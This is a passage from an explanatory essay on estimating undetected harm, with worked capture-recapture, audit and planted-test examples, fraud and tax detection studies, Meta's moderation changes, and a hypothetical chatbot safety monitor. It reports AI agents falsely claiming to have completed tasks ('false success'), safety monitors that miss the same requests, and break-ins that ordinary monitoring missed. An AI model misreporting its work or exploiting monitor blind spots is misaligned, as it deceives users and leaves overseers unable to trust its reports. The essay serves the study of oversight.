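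A chatbot company could publish a similar range. It would have to explain why it considers an odds ratio of 2 plausible and one of 10 implausible, and its own lists would provide no evidence for that choice.

### Dividing the cases, or adding a list

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common ways to deal with dependence between lists. Researchers can record the features that make some cases easier to find and assume that the lists are independent among cases with the same features, or they can collect more lists.

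The earlier example of 500 stalking and 500 fraud conversations shows how the first approach works. The safeguard flagged 700 of them, people escalated 210, and 185 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 700 × 210 ÷ 185, or about 795. Estimating each type separately gives 450 × 200 ÷ 180 = 500 for stalking and 250 × 10 ÷ 5 = 500 for fraud, which add up to the correct total of 1,000.

The estimate comes out right because the example assumes that, within each kind of harm, people are equally likely to escalate flagged and missed cases. Real frauds vary, and both the classifier and the victims will find the clumsy ones easier to spot. Dividing the cases also leaves fewer in each group. The fraud estimate depends on an overlap of five cases. An overlap of four would have given 625, and six would have given 417.

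A third list provides some evidence about dependence between the first two. Suppose another company's classifier finds 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the main example:

| On the new list | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the safeguard | 42 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 6 |

The company now knows the counts in all four cells for these 100 conversations, including six that the safeguard did not flag and no person escalated. The odds ratio across the 100 is 42 × 6 ÷ (49 × 3), or 1.7, so the company's flags and escalations are not independent.

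Estimating the rest requires assuming that the same ratio applies to conversations not on the new list. Among those, 168 were both flagged and escalated, 441 were only flagged, and 27 were only escalated. The formula gives 1.7 × 441 × 27 ÷ 168, or about 120 conversations on none of the three lists. This raises the estimated total from 800 to about 860, which is better but still well below 1,000.

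The estimate is too low because the new classifier also mostly found obvious cases. Among the conversations it missed, the odds ratio is 3.7, and 264 are on no list. The company could learn this only from another source. The French review recommends at least three sources because researchers always need an additional one to assess the dependence between those they have. It found only one study that used three. With four or more lists, the assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge whether it is plausible.

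### Using a random audit as one of the lists

Dependence between the lists stops being a problem if one of them is a random sample, since chance alone decides which cases it contains. It then doesn't matter how unrepresentative the other list is. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Cancer registry staff then reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly selected patients and found 31 recurrences, of which the hospitals had reported only 12.

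The basic formula gives 64 × 31 ÷ 12, or 165. Doerfler and colleagues use a more precise one, which counts the reported cases once and scales up only the others. The hospitals had reported no recurrence for 965 of the patients. The sample included 188 of these, and 19 of the 188 had in fact had a recurrence:

estimated total = 64 + 19 × 965 ÷ 188 = 162

The 95% interval is 130 to 204, compared with 113 to 206 for an estimate from the random sample alone. By this estimate, the hospitals had reported only about 40% of recurrences. Their reports still made the estimate more precise, because the researchers only had to estimate recurrences among the patients who had not been reported.

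If the chatbot company audits 100,000 of its unflagged conversations, it should find about 30 misses, three of which people had already escalated. From the other 27, it can estimate that there are about 270 unseen misses. The audit also directly measures how often people escalate a miss (3 in 30, or 10%), which comparing flags with escalations cannot do. The company can use this rate to calculate an odds ratio of about 3.9.

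The company could be badly wrong if it used that ratio in later months instead of repeating the audits. Three in 30 is compatible with a true share from 2% to 27%, and so with an odds ratio from about 1.2 to 20. A more serious problem is that the ratio can change. In the earlier retraining example, the classifier learned to catch all 100 missed threats but none of the 200 missed scams. If people kept escalating the same 240 conversations, 237 of them would now be on both lists, and the odds ratio would rise to about 28. Using the old ratio, the company would estimate 27 unseen misses when there were 197.

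### Whether two detectors miss the same cases

A company could also compare two automated detectors, which would at least give it long lists of cases. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested two kinds of detector on "false success", in which an AI agent falsely claims to have finished a task. An agent might tell an airline passenger that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Advani could check both detectors against the database, which shows what happened.

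One detector was a small classifier trained to recognize words that tend to accompany false success. The other used a language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent had completed the task. When each flagged the 10% of transcripts it scored as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best language model caught 13%. The language models tended to judge a task complete when the agent sounded confident. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each method caught some cases that the other missed.

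A correlation of 0.41 suggests that the two methods are neither independent nor interchangeable, but it is not an odds ratio and can't go into the formula. Capture-recapture needs the number of false successes that both methods flag, and the estimate is very sensitive to that number. Out of 100 false successes, the classifier would flag 72 and the language model 13. If the methods were independent, both would flag about nine of the same cases, which gives an estimate of 104. If the classifier also flagged all 13, the estimate would be 72, omitting the 28 cases that both missed. If the overlap were five, the estimate would be 187.

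Safety monitors seem to catch the same requests more often than they would if they were independent. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that monitors mainly catch requests the model would have refused anyway, and that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would.

### Several reports of the same incident

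Cities rely on residents to report fallen trees and broken hydrants, so few reports can mean either few problems or little reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations using only the reports. Once someone reports a fallen tree, the city knows it is there and can count how often other people report it.

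Liu and colleagues assume that reports of an incident arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which makes them a Poisson process. The estimated rate is

reports per day = Σ Mᵢ ÷ Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the time of the first report of incident i, eᵢ is when the researchers stop counting, and Mᵢ is the number of further reports in between. They stop when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum period. Suppose a neighbourhood has three fallen trees on record:

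| Tree | Days from first report to inspection | Further reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

Four further reports in 50 days is a rate of 0.08 a day, so someone reports a newly fallen tree after 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5 days, on average. Including the first reports would give seven in 50 days, but that rate is too high because a tree gets into the records only if it has at least one report.

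The rate also gives the chance that anyone reports a tree before it is gone. If it lies there for T days,

share ever reported = 1 − e^(−rate × T)

The city receives reports of 80% of fallen trees that lie on the ground for 20 days, so 80 such trees on record would imply about 100 in all. The share falls to 33% for trees that neighbours clear away after five days. The city doesn't know how long the unreported trees lay, so its estimate of their number is less certain than its estimate of the reporting rate.

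Liu and colleagues studied 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. City inspectors had recorded which requests concerned the same problem, and the cleaned data contained 81,638 separate incidents. The researchers also analysed about 949,000 requests in Chicago. The threefold differences in reporting speed between neighbourhoods remained among similar incidents. On average, a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to notice, the delays were 111 and 221 days.

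In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were richer, whiter and more densely populated, and where more people had degrees. Incident counts would have suggested a different pattern, because areas with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly slower reporting.

The researchers could check their predicted delays against Tropical Storm Isaias because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. The storm hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing neighbourhoods than at dating a particular fallen tree.

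The method fails if reports are not independent. One resident who calls five times would be counted as five witnesses, so Liu and colleagues used anonymised caller details to remove repeat calls where they could. They also warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning, because the few people who could report them are likely to talk to one another.

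Many incidents also never get a second report. The researchers' main model puts 66% of the New York incidents in a group that can produce only one report. They suggest that some of these were personal requests, such as pruning a particular tree, and that in other cases an official had put up a sign saying the city already knew about the problem. Duplicates can't show how many problems of this kind go unreported.

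Later work adds inspections that don't depend on complaints. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a model by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that combines 9.6 million biased reports by New Yorkers with a million government inspection ratings, which are sparse but unbiased. In this model, too, reporting rates were higher in richer neighbourhoods.

### Conversations with a single reader

Several people may report the same fallen tree, but a private chatbot conversation has only one reader, so a second complaint about it is just a repeat from the same person. Duplicate reports therefore can't reveal how many harmful conversations go unreported. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a way to pool individuals' reports of harm, but it has the same gap. Calculating how often members of a group suffer harm requires the group's reporting rate, which the reports do not supply.

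Some harm reaches people outside the conversation. If a user has a chatbot write a scam email and sends it to 500 people, any of them can report it, mostly without consulting one another. If the company could link these reports to one another and to the conversation, it could estimate how quickly people report such emails and how many scams end before anyone reports them. But the recipients may not know that a chatbot wrote the email.

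For conversations that stay private, a company can look for duplicates of a kind of failure instead of an incident. The statistics go back to I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has seen 100 birds and eight of the species only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%. In general,

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all cases seen

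Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this formula to software testing. They count every time a test user encounters a bug, and estimate the chance that the next user will encounter one nobody has found. A list with one entry per bug would not work, because every bug would appear exactly once.

The estimate, described as a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true risk was 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true risk in 43% of the runs. A developer who wants protection against an unlucky sample needs a confidence limit.

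*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance that the next session tested will show a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the risk is low enough. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 sessions in which people had worked with AI coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol identified and described the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to establish, at the 95% confidence level, that the chance was below 10%.

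A cheaper labeller can label most of the sessions if every failure has some chance of a proper check. This reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but the developer had to run 8,943 sessions in total. Li and colleagues also point out that the limit does not account for severity. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions could be catastrophic yet barely change the result.

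Both methods assume that the cases are a random sample of what users will meet, but escalations are not random. The estimated chance of a new kind of miss also depends on how the misses are classified. The company's 30 escalated misses consist of 27 threats and three scams. If "threat" and "scam" are the only kinds, neither appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If the scams are classified separately as a fake invoice, a false romance and a bogus investment, each of those kinds appears once and the estimate is 10%. Either estimate applies only to the next miss that someone escalates. A low chance of a new kind also doesn't imply few unseen misses, since all 270 could be threats and scams.

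### Planted test cases

A company can avoid depending on reports by planting its own cases. Staff write harmful conversations, send them through the system from test accounts and count how many the safeguard flags. Because the company knows how many it planted, it can calculate recall on them directly.

Suppose staff plant 200 stalking and 200 fraud conversations in the example with 500 real ones of each, and the safeguard flags 180 and 100. Its recall is then 90% for stalking and 50% for fraud. Among real conversations, it flagged 450 about stalking and 250 about fraud. Dividing by recall gives

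450 ÷ 0.9 + 250 ÷ 0.5 = 500 + 500 = 1,000

which is the correct total, without any escalations or random reading.

The planted conversations have to be as hard to detect as the real ones. If staff wrote overly obvious fraud and the safeguard caught 80% of it, the company would estimate 313 real fraud conversations instead of 500. Users who want to avoid detection have a reason to be subtler than employees writing test cases.

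Advani's experiments illustrate how much the choice of test cases can matter. The classifier for false success had an AUC of 0.94 when its test transcripts were drawn at random from the same collection as its training data. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUC fell to about 0.67, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new field raised a simpler classifier's AUC from about 0.70 to between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani had honest admissions of failure rewritten in a confident style, roughly 20–25% of verdicts changed.

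Planted tests measure recall only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. If real traffic also contained 300 grooming conversations in coded language that the safeguard never flagged, the calculation would still give 1,000 harmful conversations and a recall of 70%. The true recall would be 700 out of 1,300, or 54%. Basing test cases on past escalations would not fix this, because people may never have escalated such a case. A random audit might find one, and staff could then write variations on it.

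Planted tests are more useful for tracking a gap the company already knows about. Three escalated scams a month are far too few to show whether a new classifier catches more scams. With 200 planted scams that the engineers have never seen, the company could detect in an afternoon that recall had improved from 50% to 70%.

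## What a change in scrutiny reveals about undetected cases

Real wrongdoing can supply an estimate of recall too, without any planted cases, if investigators start looking harder for reasons unrelated to how much of it there is. The extra cases they find then indicate how many they had been missing. The method rests on a simple identity:

cases found = true cases × chance of detection

A single count can't reveal both unknowns. If tax inspectors catch 30 shops in a town hiding income, there could be 60 such shops with a 50% chance of detection, or 300 with a 10% chance. Suppose instead that two similar towns each have 100 cheating shops, and that inspectors normally catch 30 in each. One town's inspector retires, and the replacement goes through every shop's books again and catches 90. If both towns have the same amount of cheating, the true number cancels out:

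cases found normally ÷ cases found under extra scrutiny = 30 ÷ 90 = 33%

The true normal detection rate is 30%, so the estimate is slightly too high, because the new inspector missed ten shops. If the new inspector had caught only 60, the estimate would have been 50%. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the normal detection rate, provided that the towns are alike and all the extra cases are genuine.

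### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) applies this reasoning to large American companies. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of them when an accounting scandal broke at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, in late 2001. Andersen's collapse forced its clients to change auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for other companies like Enron.

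The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and was detected by the end of 2003. The new scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct, because it began before the collapse, which nobody had expected. The table shows results for four measures of misconduct, with case counts calculated from the published totals and detection rates.

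| Misconduct that came to light | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| All securities fraud class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement by the financial regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

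New auditors are in a good position to find false accounts, but they are unlikely to uncover a price-fixing agreement, which can also lead to a class action. The regulator had little to gain from pursuing cases that involved a defunct auditor. Dyck and colleagues therefore base their best estimate on the top two rows, which together give a detection rate of 33% (95% interval 24% to 45%). By this estimate, two out of three frauds went undetected in normal times.

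In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by the detection rate of 0.332 gives an estimate that 10.2% of large companies, or about one in ten, were committing fraud, whether or not it was detected, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Using the 47% detection rate for class actions would give 7.2%. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies was committing fraud.

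"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. The class actions ended in settlements of at least $3 million, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. Companies may also correct their accounts for reasons other than fraud. The same calculation implies that 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year, but some of those errors may have mattered little.

### Were Andersen's clients typical?

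If Andersen's clients had committed twice as much fraud as other companies, more of it would have been detected even without extra scrutiny. A ratio of 33% would then correspond to a normal detection rate of up to 66%.

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998–2000, before the collapse, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent. Four measures count misconduct that somebody eventually caught, so a lower detection rate could have hidden more fraud among Andersen's clients. The other four are more useful because they use statistical models to detect signs of manipulation in a company's published accounts. Andersen's clients looked about the same as other companies or slightly better on these four.

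Compared with other auditors, Andersen had about twice the share of utilities among its clients and far fewer banks and insurers. When the researchers dropped one industry at a time, the estimate based on corrected accounts stayed between 31% and 37%. But when they left out communications and transport companies, the estimate based on frauds exposed through auditors rose from 29% to 59%. The whole sample has only 21 of those frauds, so a few companies can change the result, and the estimate based on corrected accounts deserves more confidence.

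Other researchers had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron was based. Leaving out companies in Texas made little difference to any of the four estimates.

As a further check, Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special attention should have faded. In those years, former Andersen clients and other companies corrected their accounts and faced action from the regulator at similar rates. The ratio for class actions was 63%, which is compatible with no difference, but 53 cases are too few to give strong evidence either way. The check also helps test whether the new auditors had merely found frauds sooner, in which case former Andersen clients should have had unusually few left to find.

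### Did the new scrutiny find everything?

The 33% detection rate assumes that the new scrutiny caught every fraud among Andersen's former clients. This is unlikely, because about a quarter of the clients who changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. If the new scrutiny caught only 80% of frauds, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Enron also made auditors and regulators more watchful everywhere, so detection at the other companies was probably above normal too. For both reasons, the true detection rate in normal times was lower than the estimate, which is why Dyck and colleagues present 10% as a lower limit on the share of companies that commit fraud.

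The estimate could also err in the opposite direction. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that another auditor would have accepted, and lawyers might sue a company already under suspicion on weaker evidence. Dyck and colleagues excluded dismissed lawsuits and small settlements from the data on auditor-exposed fraud, but such filters can't remove every doubtful case. If some of the extra cases were not genuine, detection was better and fraud was less common than the estimate suggests. The lower limit therefore depends on the extra cases being real and Andersen's clients being typical.

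Most estimates that use other methods are higher. In a survey the paper cites, finance chiefs thought 18% of companies managed their earnings to misrepresent their performance. One economic model suggests that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation comes to light. These studies define misconduct differently, so they don't confirm the 10% figure, but they make it less likely that the Andersen comparison greatly exaggerates the problem.

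### Tax audits that miss income

A collapse like Andersen's is rare, but some investigators are always more thorough than others. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, set out a method that models committing a violation and detecting it as separate events. For a tax return, let p(x) be the chance that a taxpayer with characteristics x, such as income and occupation, has hidden income. Let d(z) be the chance that an examiner with characteristics z, such as years of experience, finds it. Then

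P(the audit finds hidden income) = p(x) × d(z)

P(the audit finds nothing) = 1 − p(x) × d(z)

An audit may find nothing because the taxpayer was honest or because the examiner overlooked something. The method finds the p and d that make the combined results of all the audits most likely. The estimate of d comes mainly from differences in how much examiners find in similar returns.

Suppose two examiners each audit 1,000 similar returns, with $10 million of hidden income in each batch. The more thorough examiner finds $8 million and the other finds $4 million. The results show that one examiner is twice as effective as the other, but they would look the same if the two had found 100% and 50% of the hidden income, or 40% and 20%. If researchers assume that the better examiner found everything, they will estimate $16 million of hidden income across the two batches instead of the actual $20 million.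 Feinstein's approach can avoid that assumption, but it must then assume specific mathematical forms for p and d, which the audits alone can't verify.

The method also requires the returns to be comparable across examiners. If an office gives its most complicated returns to its best examiners, those examiners will find more hidden income partly because there is more to find. The model has to adjust for this using the taxpayers' recorded characteristics.

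The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, applies the method to audits of randomly selected returns. Ordinary audits concentrate on returns that look suspicious, so their results are a poor guide to taxpayers in general. Under a programme that began in 2001, the IRS selected about 46,000 returns at random, including extra high-income returns so it could study that group separately, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. Random selection removes this bias, but the IRS acknowledges that examiners most likely miss some of the unreported income in the returns they audit.

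Correcting for what examiners miss raises estimated underpayment through underreporting on individual returns from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. By that estimate, the audits found about 52% of the total. If they had found 60%, the total would be about $242 billion, and if they had found 45%, about $322 billion. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why its examiners miss so much. According to GAO, the IRS said in July 2025 that it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in the estimates due in summer 2026.

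Some income, such as cash wages that leave no record or money in a foreign account, may be impossible for any examiner to find. Comparing good examiners with poor ones reveals nothing about income that both always miss. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, has recommended separate estimates for the informal economy and offshore evasion.

A chatbot company could compare its reviewers in the same way if it assigned them conversations at random. But in the running example, an audit of 100,000 unflagged conversations would include only about 30 misses. If one reviewer found 12 and another found 6, the difference could easily be due to chance.

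### Meta's reduction in automated enforcement

In January 2025, Meta reduced its scrutiny of some content. It kept searching proactively for illegal and high-severity material but began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing content.

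A platform that detects less harmful content will remove less, even if users post as much of it as before. Meta's removals fell from nearly 2.4 billion pieces in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta's Free Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. In several policy areas, Meta also found a smaller share of the removed content before users reported it. Social Media Today noted a steep drop in action against bullying and harassment in the second quarter.

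Total removals can change for many other reasons. A software bug caused part of the fall in one category of hateful content. Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that the number of fake accounts removed from Facebook per quarter fell from 1.4 billion at the end of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to about 1.1 billion by the end of the year. Automated systems were the first to find more than 99% of these accounts throughout the period, so that share did not reflect the swings.

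A fall in the share of removed posts that software finds doesn't necessarily mean that user reports have replaced the software. Suppose software removes 900 posts and reports lead to the removal of another 100, so the software finds 90%. If the software then removes 450 and reports lead to the removal of 150, its share falls to 75%. The software removes 450 fewer posts, but reports account for only 50 more. The other 400 could be harmful posts that are still up or harmless ones that the software used to remove by mistake.

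Meta emphasises mistaken removals. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter the reduction exceeded 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). SMEX, a digital rights organisation, replied that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes. That is true of the number of mistakes, but the share of removals that were wrong also seems to have fallen slightly. By the third quarter it was about one in ten on Facebook.

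Avoiding mistakes can't easily explain the whole fall in removals. If 10–20% of removals were wrong, eliminating every mistake would have reduced the total by at most 20%, but it fell by about a third. The comparison is rough because the estimate of mistakes excluded large spam attacks, which the total may include.

### Did people see more harmful content?

Prevalence, measured as a share of views, should be a better guide because it doesn't depend on how much Meta removes. On Facebook, the clearest change was in violent and graphic content:

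| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second, 2025 | Increased again | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewers' training and procedures |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
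| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

Meta attributes some of the increase in early 2025 to weaker enforcement. The fall at the end of the year also suggests that enforcement affects prevalence, since prevalence dropped by about a fifth when Meta adjusted its automated detection. But the largest recorded increase came in a quarter when the labelling also changed, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in the same figure to better-trained labellers. Meta could separate the effects of enforcement and labelling by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample from an earlier quarter.

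The latest rise is hard to interpret for a similar reason: some of it could come from the AI tools Meta had begun using to measure prevalence.

The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. Prevalence in most other areas stayed about the same. Much of the content Meta stopped removing may therefore have been harmless or had few viewers. However, Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, so prevalence can stay level while people see more of what the old rules prohibited.

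The Center for Countering Digital Hate's before-and-after study of Facebook comments found much larger increases. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments about members of Congress rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. These results don't contradict Meta's figures, because 30,000 comments would be a tiny fraction of everything people see on Facebook.

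Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers* reports that the centre used an AI classifier to find the comments. A classifier that makes the same errors in both periods can still reveal a large change. But the counts can't show how much of the increase came from Meta leaving more abuse online and how much came from people writing more of it. The second period also followed a change of president, which could have made political arguments angrier.

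Dyck and colleagues could compare Andersen's clients with other companies over the same two years, so events that affected all of them largely cancelled out. Meta's published figures have no comparison group. If Meta had kept the old enforcement for a random sample of posts and judged all posts by the same rules, the difference between the two groups would have shown how much harmful content the old systems had been stopping. The figures make it likely that weaker enforcement exposed people to more violent content, but they don't show how much more.

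### Rerunning a stronger monitor on old records

An AI developer can raise scrutiny without changing anything else by running a new monitor on conversations it has already stored. Users can't have reacted to a monitor that didn't exist when they wrote. The old and new monitors also run on the same conversations, which avoids the main doubt about Andersen's clients, that they might have differed from everyone else.

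Suppose the chatbot company in the running example reruns a stronger monitor on a month's records. Among the 300 conversations that the old safeguard missed, the new monitor finds all 100 threats and 50 of the 200 scams, and people confirm that these conversations are harmful. The company now knows of 850 harmful conversations, leaving aside its few escalated scams, so

old safeguard's recall ≤ 700 ÷ 850 = 82%

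The true recall is 70%, because the new monitor still misses 150 scams. The company has proved that the old safeguard missed at least 150 conversations. It would need a random audit to estimate the rest.

The developer should keep the old monitor running for a while after it deploys the new one. Suppose the old safeguard flags 700 harmful conversations in March, and the two monitors together flag 935 in April. That looks like an increase of 34%. Running both monitors on both months would explain it:

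| Harmful conversations flagged | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard alone | 700 | 770 |
| Both monitors together | 850 | 935 |

If users have not changed their methods, harmful use has risen by about 10%, and better detection accounts for a further 21% (1.10 × 1.21 is about 1.34). With only the figures of 700 and 935, the company couldn't tell a rise in misuse from an improvement in its own software.

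The New Indian Express reports that Meta has similarly run AI sweeps to find material that its earlier child safety systems missed. In early tests, Meta's newer AI also detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. If the people and the AI examined the same content and the extra detections were correct, the human teams found at most half of the solicitation in it.

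Anthropic also increased its scrutiny in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its stored transcripts, much as Enron's collapse had prompted a second look at Andersen's clients. Ordinary monitoring had caught none of the four break-ins, but four cases are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. Even if the cases were independent and the searches had found every break-in, monitoring that catches half of all break-ins would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.
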